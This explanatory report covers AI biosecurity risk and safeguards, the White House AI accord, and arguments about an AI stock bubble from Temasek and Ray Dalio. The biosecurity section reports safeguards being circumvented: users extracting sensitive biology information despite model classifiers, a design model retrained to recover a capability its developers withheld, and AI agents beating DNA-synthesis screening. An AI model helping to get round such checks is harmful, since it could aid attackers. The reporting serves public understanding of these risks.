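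One protection is a set of classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block answers on a narrow range of weapons topics. The other is tighter security to make the model harder to steal, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers.

It is less clear how well the safeguards work. Almost 90 per cent of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. But only 11 per cent of them used Opus 4, so the result is better evidence about older protections than newer ones. They were also answering biology questions, many of which a model ought to answer for a student. A company that blocks too much obstructs the people who develop vaccines, but if it blocks too little, a patient attacker can assemble what he needs from innocent-looking questions.

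Design tools are harder to protect. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses known to infect people out of its training data. Other researchers then retrained the published model on data about such viruses, which, according to Chan and colleagues, gave it a modest version of the ability the developers had tried to prevent.

### Hands-on skill and the reply to it

Sceptics think that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Textbooks and papers have been in libraries for decades, and biological attacks have remained very rare. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s. It tried repeatedly to use biological weapons but is not known to have killed anyone with them. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 were sent by a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory, who already had the skills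 and the access. The trial by Hong and colleagues fits this history, even though its organisers made the task easier than it would be for a terrorist by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the work.

Models have improved since 2025, but that is the weakest of several responses to this, because better answers to written questions don't automatically improve a user's manual skill.

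A better answer is that hands-on skill may be easier to acquire than the sceptics assume. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, a task the organisers had expected to be much harder. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis that calls the skill barrier overstated and reports that current models can accurately guide a user through the reconstruction of a known virus. But only another laboratory trial could show whether novices would succeed with that guidance.

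Machines may also replace some of the laboratory skill. In three laboratory experiments, a robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Few terrorists own such a robot, but companies offer automated laboratory work as a service, and more will.

The history of failed attacks is also less reassuring than it looks, because Aum Shinrikyo's scientists made mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught. If such a group lacked expert advice, AI has now made it easy to get. The concern is therefore people who nearly have the skills already, such as a graduate student or a small group with one competent member, and neither of the large trials tested people like that.

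On current evidence, the sceptics are right about complete beginners. It is not yet clear whether they are also right about people with some training, and it would be unwise to wait for an attack to find out.

### Catastrophic or existential

An engineered disease could be far worse than a natural one, because a person might select a virus for how many people it kills, and natural selection doesn't. In September Bill Gates warned that AI could set off events that cause a "billion deaths", according to Business Today's *Bill Gates warns AI could trigger events causing ‘billion deaths’* (2026). That would be the worst disaster in history, though about seven in eight people would survive it.

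The survivors would probably recover, so even this would not strictly be an existential catastrophe. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and Europe recovered. Diseases rarely reach every remote community, some people usually resist infection, and frightened people stay at home. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the most dangerous AI development, lists new biological weapons among the possible results of misuse but says humanity could probably survive them. It treats loss of control as the greater and less reversible danger. Its case for a halt depends on that ranking, but its reasoning about misuse is sound without it.

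Some arguments support Mazumdar-Shaw's view. An attacker could release more than one disease, or release the same one in many places. Modern cities depend on power, food deliveries and clean water as medieval villages did not, so a plague that disrupted these could kill many people who were never infected. A nuclear state that believed a rival had caused the outbreak might also retaliate. These possibilities make a permanent collapse conceivable, though each requires something further to go wrong.

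Whether a danger counts as existential makes little difference for most practical purposes. A government should spend heavily to prevent ten million deaths either way. The distinction matters more when someone ranks the dangers, as Mazumdar-Shaw did with the word "real". Bioterrorism is more plausibly the nearer danger, since it needs only a malicious person and a somewhat better tool, but her claim that it is the truly existential one is much harder to defend.

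### Self-governance and the White House Accord

Eight days before Mazumdar-Shaw spoke, President Trump praised AI companies for their "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He had just signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI) with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

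*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities, including biosecurity and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor also checks it, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Banks use a similar arrangement. It can work well, but in banking a regulator with legal powers backs it.

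The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on boards is softer. Each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

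Deadlines a few weeks away are better than none, and outsiders will be able to see whether the companies have met at least some of them. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and each will choose and presumably pay its own. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports no stated consequences for a company that ignores the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the administration's AI task force began work in October, it told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The threat isn't empty, because a government can put pressure on a company without a specific law, but nobody can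 say in advance what would lead it to do so.

For biological weapons, the larger gap is the developers that did not sign. They include both Reflection and the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, as well as the universities and small firms that make many of the design tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. These tools would still be available even if all six signatories kept every promise.

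### Promises and laws

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they already exist. Anthropic tightened its protections in 2025 before any American law required it to, and its staff knew far more about the model than a legislator could. A company can also change a filter in a day, while a parliament may need years to correct a badly drafted rule. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, according to Common Dreams. He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would stand in the way of a brighter future. If AI speeds up the development of vaccines, as Mazumdar-Shaw's own industry hopes, then a rule that slows AI also leads to deaths that earlier vaccines would have prevented.

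The first argument for binding rules is that competition discourages strict filters, just as it discourages long tests. A law also applies to companies that would never have taken these precautions voluntarily. The public suffers most of the harm from an epidemic, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing one, even if it now has to warn investors about catastrophic risks.

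The two can be combined, as in California's 2025 law, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Companies write their own frameworks, so the technical details can change without a new law, but they break the law if they don't follow them. The fine is small for companies of this size. The European Union's AI Act goes further, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for makers of general-purpose models.

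Binding law has also failed in this field. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly ran a vast weapons programme in breach of it. The convention still has no inspectors. For the states that Balakrishnan mentioned, a ban without inspection may be little better than a promise.

Mazumdar-Shaw's claim is strongest for the companies that make DNA to order. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a computer design into a physical molecule. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have voluntarily checked orders and customers since 2009. The usual method compares an order with known dangerous sequences, so it may miss a new design that does the same harm with a different sequence. In one set of tests, AI agents did better than the typical expert at getting past such checks, so the screening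 software will need constant improvement.

A voluntary system also lets an attacker order from any supplier that doesn't check, and suppliers that skip the checks can charge less. Legally requiring every supplier to check would remove that price advantage, at a modest cost to honest customers such as Biocon. It would also work whichever AI model the attacker had used.

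## Temasek on what could end the AI rally

Rohit Sipahimalani told the Milken summit that an unwinding of the AI trade was the biggest risk in financial markets. He did not think it was imminent, though he thought 2027 might be bumpy. He said it could be started by fears about safety, tighter regulation, or customers getting too little for their money. AI shares fell sharply within a month, and regulation was the immediate cause. Whether customers get enough for their money is harder to determine and probably matters more, because the big technology companies are spending so much on data centres that they will recover the money only if customers soon pay much more for AI than they do now.

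### An investor on both sides of the sale

The portfolio of Temasek, Singapore's state investor, reached a record S$518 billion (about US$400 billion) in the year to March 2026, according to ANI's *Temasek Ramps Up AI Bet as Portfolio Hits Record $400B* (2026). It returned 10.5 per cent that year and 7.1 per cent a year over ten years.

*How Temasek is leveraging AI for better all-round performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 43 per cent of Temasek's portfolio consists of stakes in Singaporean companies, such as the bank DBS, Singapore Airlines and the engineering group ST Engineering. Temasek also owns part of OpenAI and Anthropic. Because it invests in companies that buy AI as well as companies that sell it, its investment chief's view on whether the buyers are satisfied is worth hearing.

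### Why an unwinding would hurt so many people

RYT9's Thai-language article *Temasek เตือนกระแสลงทุน AI สะดุด อาจเป็นความเสี่ยงใหญ่สุดต่อตลาดการเงิน* gives the fullest account of Sipahimalani's remarks. He said AI had kept the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, near its record even though bond yields had risen. Big AI-related companies' profits were still strong, but about half the shares in the Russell 3000, a much broader American index, had fallen at least 20 per cent from their highs in June.

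Both can be true because these indices give large companies more weight. An index of one company worth $90 billion and ten worth $1 billion each would still rise if all ten lost a fifth of their value and the large one gained 3 per cent. If the large company then fell too, no gains would offset the losses and the index would fall.

Investors have at least $25.3 trillion in large companies with direct exposure to AI, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026). Buying foreign shares offers less protection than it used to. South Korea and Taiwan, which sell chips to American companies, now make up nearly half of the main index of emerging-market shares, about double their weight in 2020, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *Rethinking Diversification in an AI-Driven World*. The index provider MSCI warns in *Scenario Analysis*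 that a portfolio spread across many countries may still depend on AI capital spending throughout.

AI shares can fall without bad news about AI. They fell in the summer of 2026, and MSCI's *Markets in Focus* attributed this mostly to investors getting out of a crowded bet. The shares that had led the rally fell furthest, while several groups of AI application companies gained. If investors had lost faith in AI's earnings, the application companies should have fallen too. Prices can recover quickly from a fall like that, but Sipahimalani's three triggers are more serious because each could reduce what AI companies earn.

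### Safety fears and regulation

According to RYT9, Sipahimalani was concerned that safety problems might push governments into stricter rules, so these two triggers are one sequence of events. For example, if an AI agent caused a blackout and a government then required six months of testing before each new release, the labs would have less to sell during those months but would still have to pay for their data centres.

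Rules can also arrive for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. Democrats did well in the American midterm elections in November, including in races for state governor, and investors feared that the winners would halt the building of data centres. CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) linked the market's fall on 5 November to that possibility. The S&P 500 lost 4.4 per cent that day, and an index of chip makers had its worst day since March 2020, losing 12.25 per cent.

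Those figures come from the World Socialist Web Site's *Wall Street plunge wipes off $3.2 trillion in market value* (2026), a partisan but detailed source. It also gives an estimate that 41 per cent of planned American data centres are in states whose new governor favours a pause. Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, has said she will ban new approvals until the state passes new laws. Local opponents of data centres complain mainly about electricity prices and water.

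CNN put the day's loss at around $2.5 trillion, according to webindia123's *AI investment fears wipe out $2.5 trillion from US markets* (2026), well below the $3.2 trillion in the socialist site's headline. MSCI calculated that global AI shares lost more than $6 trillion between 30 September and 6 November. Over the same period, AI-related sectors fell about 14 per cent, while a group of industries with little exposure to AI rose about 5 per cent, according to 中财网's *AI抛售超6万亿美元 低AI敞口行业逆势涨5%* (2026). So over those weeks investors were turning against AI more than against shares in general, although on 5 November they sold almost everything.

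A building pause would hurt some AI companies more than others. Nvidia sells chips for new data centres, so it would lose orders at once. A company that already owns data centres might even gain, since it could charge more if nobody was allowed to build new ones. On 5 November investors mostly acted before working out which companies would lose and which might gain.

By 11 November the S&P 500 was back within 2.6 per cent of its record, according to The Daily News' *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026). It then fell to more than 11 per cent below the record before recovering to 5.3 per cent below it by 1 December, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Nvidia was still about 34 per cent below its record, set on 6 October, the day before Sipahimalani spoke. Nvidia may have caused some of that drop itself, as Congress was questioning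 its chief executive about its chips and China. Sipahimalani correctly predicted trouble, but it came sooner than he expected.

### What $740 billion has to earn

His remaining trigger is customers seeing too little return, a risk that depends on the amounts being spent as well as on sentiment. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (which owns Google) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total could reach about $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

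Suppose they spend all $740 billion on assets that last five years, and that their investors want 8 per cent a year, because they could earn that elsewhere at similar risk. The assets then have to earn back their cost plus 8 per cent a year on whatever part of it is still outstanding. This works like the repayments on a five-year loan, and the formula is the same:

annual cash profit = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

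Here r is the yearly return, 0.08, and n is the life, 5 years. The answer is about $185 billion a year. In the first year, $59 billion of that is the investors' return and $126 billion pays back part of the cost.

Cash profit here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff. If running costs take half of revenue, the companies need this one year's spending to bring in about $370 billion of revenue a year.

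The result depends heavily on how long the assets last:

| Life of the assets | Cash profit needed per year | Revenue needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $287 billion | $574 billion |
| 5 years | $185 billion | $371 billion |
| 8 years | $129 billion | $258 billion |
| 15 years | $86 billion | $173 billion |

If a new chip does the same work using a fraction of the electricity, owners of older chips have to cut prices to keep customers. Fast progress in chips therefore helps AI users but hurts anyone who bought chips even a year earlier. Eventually an older chip isn't worth running, although a chip usually still works after three years.

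The example makes the target too high in some ways:

- Not all the spending is on AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery vehicles, for instance.
- Some AI never appears as AI revenue. Meta uses it to choose which advertisements people see, and all four companies can use it to write software with fewer engineers.
- Buildings and power connections outlast chips. If 40 per cent of the money went on buildings that last 20 years and the rest on five-year equipment, the revenue needed would fall from $371 billion to about $283 billion.

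It also leaves out tax, the wait before a new data centre opens and, by far the biggest omission, spending in other years. AdvisorAnalyst quotes a forecast that the large American cloud companies will spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. If they spend exactly $1 trillion, then on the original assumptions the assets bought from 2025 to 2027 will together need to generate about $540 billion a year in cash profit, or nearly $1.1 trillion in revenue.

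### Whether customers will pay it

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Annualised revenue is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Forecasters with strong records had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year.

$100 billion is a little over a quarter of $370 billion, but the two figures measure different things. If a customer pays OpenAI $100 and OpenAI passes $60 of it to Microsoft for computing, only the $60 helps pay for Microsoft's data centres. But Google and Microsoft also sell AI directly to customers, and the $100 billion doesn't include that revenue.

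As a rough guide, if the labs' revenue doubled every year, it would pass $370 billion in just under two years. That growth would be fast, but the labs have beaten forecasts before. Reaching $1.1 trillion would take about three and a half years, by which time the chips bought in 2025 would be near the end of their five-year lives. So 2026's spending looks recoverable on its own. The larger risk is that companies raise their spending every year based on revenue that hasn't arrived yet.

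Some of the revenue is also hard to interpret, because AI companies finance one another. A chip maker might invest $10 billion in a lab, which then spends the money on its chips. The sale is real, but it is weak evidence that anyone outside the industry wants the product. *AI and the limits of global diversification*, by the asset manager Prescient, compares this with the late 1990s, when Lucent and Nortel helped their telecoms customers pay for equipment. Prescient doesn't think today's demand is artificial, but it suggests watching whether the use of AI spreads beyond the companies that finance one another.

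Most of the money must eventually come from businesses that use AI, and the best evidence about their returns comes from particular projects. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub, a software company, rebuilt the program behind its coding agent in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that team had five members who each cost $250,000 a year, one year would have cost $1.25 million.

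That is an excellent return, but GitHub belongs to Microsoft and sells AI tools, so it has an interest in publicizing the result. Programming also suits AI unusually well, because tests quickly show whether the new program works. A hospital or an insurer may find it much harder to tell whether AI has improved its decisions.

Evidence about the profits of whole companies is much weaker. In June two Temasek managers gave an interview to the technology news site The Information, which 龙 summarised in Chinese in *从250亿到750亿，淡马锡加速布局AI*. Martin Fichtner described a virtuous circle in which businesses use AI to cut costs, so they pay the AI companies more, which justifies more data centres and better models. He said DBS and other large companies in Temasek's portfolio had begun to use AI widely and to cut labour, which gave Temasek a more direct sense of AI's value. But he thought the circle depended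 on whether there was a return on investment. Asked where AI was still failing inside companies, the other manager, Aftab Mathur, said it was too early to tell.

It's a candid answer from a company that plans to put tens of billions more into AI. The possibility Sipahimalani described in October was not remote, because Temasek's own people had said four months earlier that they could not yet judge what the investment depended on.

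Customers could also benefit from AI while investors do badly. If a company saves $1 million with AI and five suppliers compete for its business, the price may fall close to what the computing costs, and the customer keeps nearly all of the saving. Something like this happened with the telecoms networks of the 1990s. The public got cheap internet connections, and many of the companies that laid the cables went bankrupt. Temasek has some protection because cheap AI would help DBS even as it hurt Anthropic.

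### Temasek's own money

Three months before the warning, Temasek had announced that it would raise AI's share of its portfolio from 6 per cent to as much as 15 per cent by 2031. CNA's *Temasek aims to more than double AI investment portfolio share* (2026) reports that Temasek saw AI's rapid advance as a "pivotal phase" full of opportunity. According to ANI, Temasek plans to invest in energy and data centres, chips, cloud services, AI models, and applications and related software.

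龙 gives slightly different figures from June, of $25 billion, or 7 per cent, rising to $75 billion by 2030. The $75 billion seems to assume that the whole portfolio grows, because 15 per cent of today's $400 billion would be only $60 billion.

At the Milken summit Sipahimalani added that Temasek wants 70 to 75 per cent of its AI holdings in publicly traded companies, up from about half. *Temasek targets more liquid AI exposure* (Asthana, 2026) reported the same target the following week. Sipahimalani said the industry changes fast and Temasek has to be able to change with it. Anyone can sell Nvidia shares in seconds, but selling a stake in a private company such as Anthropic can take months and may need the company's consent. He said Temasek would therefore limit its stakes in private labs.

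If Temasek meets both targets in full, private and listed AI companies will each make up a larger share of its portfolio, so it does not seem to be retreating from the labs. AI is now 6 per cent of the portfolio, and about half of that is in private companies. Private AI companies would rise from roughly 3 per cent of the portfolio to between 3.75 and 4.5 per cent, and listed AI shares from about 3 per cent to around 11. Most of the new money would go into shares Temasek can sell quickly.

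Other Temasek executives sounded relaxed that week. On 1 October its head of North America was comfortable with the level of AI spending. At the Forbes conference on 7 October, the day of Sipahimalani's warning, chief executive Dilhan Pillay Sandrasegaran called the capital going into AI "phenomenal" and said it could be more spread out, according to CNA's *‘Phenomenal’ amount of capital going into AI could be more spread out* (2026). His complaint was more about where the money goes than how much there is. It fits the July plan, which divides Temasek's investment among five parts of the industry so that it doesn't depend on one of them winning.

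Mubadala, a state investor in Abu Dhabi, has taken a similar approach to AI. In 2024 it was a founding partner of MGX, a fund that invests in AI models, chips and data centres. Mubadala and Temasek are both government-owned, so neither is likely to face many clients withdrawing their money after a bad month. Such withdrawals force many other investors to sell when prices are low.

### Fearing a fall and buying anyway

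Sipahimalani can sincerely call a fall in AI shares his biggest worry and still buy them. For example, an investor who sees a 25 per cent chance that the shares will halve and a 75 per cent chance that they will rise 30 per cent expects to gain 10 per cent on average. He also doesn't know when a fall will come, and if he sells a year too early, he could miss a gain larger than the loss he avoids.

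Temasek's loss would also depend on how much of its portfolio is in AI. If AI made up 15 per cent and those holdings lost half their value, Temasek would lose 7.5 per cent of its total, or about one average year's return. At today's 6 per cent, it would lose 3 per cent. The total loss would be greater, because a fall that large would pull down other shares too. MSCI estimates that a mixed portfolio would lose 6 per cent in one of its scenarios for stress in the AI supply chain, with gains in government bonds offsetting part of the loss. Temasek holds mostly shares in companies, so bonds would offset less of its loss.

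Temasek also has most of its buying still to do. An investor who plans to buy shares every year until 2031 should welcome a fall in 2027, provided prices later recover. They would recover if the fall came from investors unwinding a crowded bet, but they might not if it came from customers deciding that AI wasn't worth the money. In that case, each purchase on the way down would add to the loss.

A less flattering explanation is the fear of missing out, which 龙 describes as the new mood among large, patient investors. A state fund would find it harder to explain to its government why it missed gains from AI than why it lost money alongside everyone else. That pressure may well influence Temasek, though nothing its executives have said proves it.

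The move into listed shares is sensible if Temasek wants to follow the industry as it changes, for example by switching from one chip maker to another over several months, but it protects much less against a sudden fall. On 5 November, much of the fall in the largest technology companies' shares came within minutes of the market opening, so even an investor who could sell in seconds would have sold at the lower price. Temasek would have had to sell before other investors to avoid the loss. Every other holder of listed AI shares can make the same plan, and if many of them act on it at once, they will cause the unwinding that Sipahimalani warned about.

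## Ray Dalio on debt, interest rates and an AI bubble

Rohit Sipahimalani thought that regulation or disappointed customers might end the AI rally, while Ray Dalio, the founder of Bridgewater, expected interest rates to end it. Dalio told the Forbes conference that AI was in a "classic bubble", which would start to burst once higher rates began to hurt, and that markets were close to that point, AsiaOne reported. His explanation of how a bubble bursts is good, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which the world's central banks own, had described many of the same weaknesses in June. It is much less clear that AI shares as a whole were in a bubble in October, or that the end was close.

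### From borrowing to forced selling

Tan (2026), in *Ray Dalio warns AI bubble may burst amid debt and rising rates*, gives the fullest account of his remarks. With some gaps filled from his other interviews in 2026, the argument goes like this:

1. AI investment is concentrated in a few companies, and it depends more and more on debt.
2. Heavy borrowing pushes interest rates up, because borrowers who compete for the same savings have to offer lenders more.
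3. Higher rates begin to hurt. New data centres cost more to finance, and investors will pay less for profits that are years away.
4. People whose wealth is in shares need cash, perhaps to repay loans, so they sell.
5. Prices fall. Lenders who accepted shares as security get nervous and ask for their money back, which forces more sales.

In October, Dalio placed markets between the second and third steps. He said rates were rising but had not "yet had a negative effect on other things". Reuters reported that borrowing costs in major economies were at multi-decade highs.

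The second step is true in general, but AI companies probably caused only a small part of the rise. The American government spends about $7 trillion a year and collects about $5 trillion (Lichtenberg, *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble*, 2026). That gap is more than three times the AI debt that companies worldwide were expected to issue in 2026. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) attributes the rise in yields that spring mainly to the war in the Middle East, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised fears of inflation, and then to worries about government finances. Dalio's later steps still work if the rise had other causes, but AI companies could then face high rates even if they stopped borrowing.

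### Money and wealth

The fourth step depends on a distinction Dalio makes in nearly every interview between money and wealth. Money is a claim on goods and services that people can spend directly, while wealth consists of things, or the capacity to produce them, which owners have to sell for money first. "Everybody says 'I'm worth a billion dollars' but OK, try to spend that," he said in Singapore, according to Prokerala's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026).

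*Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an example Dalio gave in August. A company raises $50 million from investors at a valuation of $1 billion. The new investors have paid for 5 per cent of the company, and everyone now values the other 95 per cent at the same price per share. The earlier owners' shares are therefore valued at $950 million, though nobody has paid that much for them. One owner could probably sell a few shares at that price, but for all of them to sell all their shares at it, buyers would have to produce $950 million in cash.

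Debt makes this dangerous. In another of Dalio's examples, an investor buys a stake in an AI company for $100 and borrows against it. Then many holders need cash at once, and the price drops to $25. If she had borrowed $50, selling the stake would leave her with no shares and a debt of $25. Her lender would probably demand repayment sooner, perhaps when the stake was worth $60, and her sale would push the price down for the next borrower.

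The amount of forced selling would depend on how many holders have borrowed. A pension fund that bought its Nvidia shares with its members' savings has no lender to repay and can wait for prices to recover. Dalio gave no figure for holdings bought with borrowed money, which is the biggest gap in his argument.

He did name two other reasons why people might need cash, one of which is a wealth tax. The richest 0.1 per cent of American households held $16.15 trillion in shares and funds in the second quarter of 2026, against $0.37 trillion for the poorer half of the country, according to *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2026). A 2 per cent tax on the $16.15 trillion would come to about $320 billion a year. Some owners could pay it from dividends or savings, but others would have to sell.

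The other is a rush of new shares. In June, SpaceX held the largest initial public offering ever, and by August its shares were trading below the offer price. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list at valuations of around $1 trillion. If each sold a 5 per cent stake, buyers would need $100 billion, and many would raise it by selling other AI shares.

### Why higher rates hit growing companies hardest

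A standard formula for the value of a share shows how the third step works:

price = yearly payout ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The payout is what the share will pay its owner next year, and the growth rate is how fast that payout rises each year afterwards. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require, roughly the yield on a safe government bond plus extra for risk.

Suppose a share will pay $3 next year, the payout grows 5 per cent a year, and investors want an annual return of 8 per cent. The price is $3 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or $100. If investors start to want 9 per cent, the price falls to $3 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or $75. A share that will pay $6 next year, with the payout growing 2 per cent a year, also starts at $100 but falls only to about $86.

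| Growth rate | Payout next year | Price at 8% | Price at 9% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8 | $100 | $89 | 11% |
| 2% | $6 | $100 | $86 | 14% |
| 5% | $3 | $100 | $75 | 25% |
| 6% | $2 | $100 | $67 | 33% |

A rise in interest rates reduces the present value of distant payments more than that of near ones. When the discount rate rises from 8 to 9 per cent, $100 due next year loses less than 1 per cent of its present value, while $100 due in twenty years loses about 17 per cent. Fast-growing companies are more exposed to this effect because most of what they will pay their owners is many years away.

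The formula is only a rough guide, because no company grows at a steady rate for ever and many AI companies pay their owners little or nothing today. But it helps to explain how AI shares could reach records while yields were rising. Investors may have come to expect faster growth. If the discount rate and the growth rate both rise by one point, the price doesn't change. Or investors may have accepted less extra return for risk, so that the discount rate stayed at 8 per cent although bonds paid more. BIS found that this extra return had shrunk markedly for the largest American shares since the pandemic, and put this down to growing complacency.

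Prices that have held up for these reasons can fall fast. If investors again wanted a 9 per cent return and cut their growth forecast from 5 to 4 per cent, the $100 share would be worth $60.

### Who is borrowing

Morgan Stanley forecast in June that global AI-related debt issuance would exceed $570 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Japan Herald's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. Gizmodo reported that Barclays expected AI to be the biggest driver of bond issuance by American companies.

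The richest borrowers can afford the interest. One extra percentage point on $570 billion costs $5.7 billion a year, shared among all the companies that borrowed, and Alphabet alone made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. These companies are borrowing because their capital spending has outgrown the cash their businesses bring in. In June the BIS put the AI spending of the five largest cloud companies at over $1 trillion for 2025 and 2026 together. It said these commitments were outpacing the companies' earnings and free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital spending, and that this had led some of them to issue debt. A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings.

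Dalio and the BIS both attribute the spending to competition. Dalio said in June that nobody can judge the right amount, so a company either spends "a ton of money" or loses market share (Bloomberg, *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money*, 2026). The BIS reached a similar result by modeling companies in a contest that only a few can win. In the model, each company has reason to spend more, but as they all do, the industry's total net gain shrinks and, in bad scenarios, becomes a loss.

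Higher rates threaten weaker companies more. Companies that build data centres for the technology giants often have little money of their own, and the BIS warned that they would be exposed if the giants cut back. Some AI borrowers get loans from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies and disclose less than banks do. Direct-lending funds have quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 per cent of their portfolios. Some of these funds were already selling assets because small investors wanted their money back.

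In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. By June, the BIS counted the sustainability of AI investment among four main pressure points in the world economy. It did not predict a crash, and it expected AI to raise productivity. But it said that higher interest rates or an AI bust could freeze lending to companies in general.

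### When suppliers fund their customers

In what the BIS calls circular financing, a chip maker or large cloud company buys a stake in an AI lab or a smaller firm that rents out computing power. The lab or firm then commits to buying from its new shareholder for years.

In the earlier example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab and the money comes back as orders. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports a profit of $7 billion. But it has paid out $13 billion and received $10 billion, so it has $3 billion less cash and a stake in the lab. This is a good deal if the lab does well, but if the lab fails, the chip maker loses the stake and a customer at the same time. If investors value the chip maker at 25 times its yearly profit and expect the $7 billion to recur every year, the deal adds $175 billion to its stock market value.

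Financing a customer can be legitimate. Car makers lend to their buyers, who repay the loans from their wages. Financing AI labs can work too if the labs earn enough from customers outside the circle of companies funding one another. The labs' revenue has grown very quickly.

The BIS also objected that companies typically disclose the terms of their private data-centre deals poorly. A technology company may have another firm build a data centre and then rent it under a long lease with an exit clause. If the builder has borrowed for fifteen years and the tenant can leave after five, the tenant appears to have little debt, and the builder's lenders carry most of the risk. The BIS said the same asset may also serve as security for more than one loan. It estimated that these private arrangements account for a sizeable share of the industry's financing and future revenue.

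Bond investors had noticed some of this. By June, they had begun to demand a larger extra yield over safer bonds to lend to some AI companies, while shares were still priced for large gains. Lenders and shareholders can both be right, because lenders get nothing extra if a company does very well and so think mostly about failure.

### Dalio's own test

GuruFocus reposted a 2024 article in which Dalio defined a bubble as a market with a high degree of six things in combination. The evidence from 2026 is stronger for some than for others:

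- **High prices by traditional measures.** This is disputed. The investor Jeremy Grantham and the historian Edward Chancellor found in January that only 1929, 1972, 1999–2000 and 2021 had seen American shares so expensive relative to long-run profits and book value. But some of the largest AI companies look cheap relative to their current profits.
- **Unsustainable conditions.** These are present. Capital spending can't outgrow the cash that pays for it indefinitely.
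- **Many new and naive buyers.** Dalio said in August that unsophisticated people were buying funds that use debt to multiply the market's gains and losses. He offered no numbers.
- **Broad optimism.** Indices were at records in early October, but about half the shares in a broad American index had fallen by at least a fifth.
- **Purchases funded by debt.** This is partly met. The $570 billion is mostly money that companies borrow for things like data centres. The criterion is about people who borrow to buy the asset itself, here AI shares, and there is less evidence on them.
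- **Large forward purchases.** These are present too. Companies have signed long contracts for chips, electricity and computing power to make sure of their supply, and the BIS thinks this may add to the overbuilding.

So two of the six signs on Dalio's list are fairly clearly present. The list leaves out new share issues, which Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management treats as a main warning sign, and by that measure 2026 looks worse. Dalio calls a bubble "a degree thing", and his description fits data centre construction better than it fits the price of every AI share. The formula behind his gauge is secret, so outsiders can't reproduce his exact reading.

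### His earlier warnings

Dalio does not see a bubble in every rally. In February 2021 his gauge put the American market at the 77th percentile of its history, according to Bridgewater, well below its levels in 1929 and 2000. The S&P 500 fell about 25 per cent between January and October 2022. In 2024, when AI shares had already risen a great deal, the gauge was at the 52nd percentile and he thought a bubble unlikely, and the shares kept rising.

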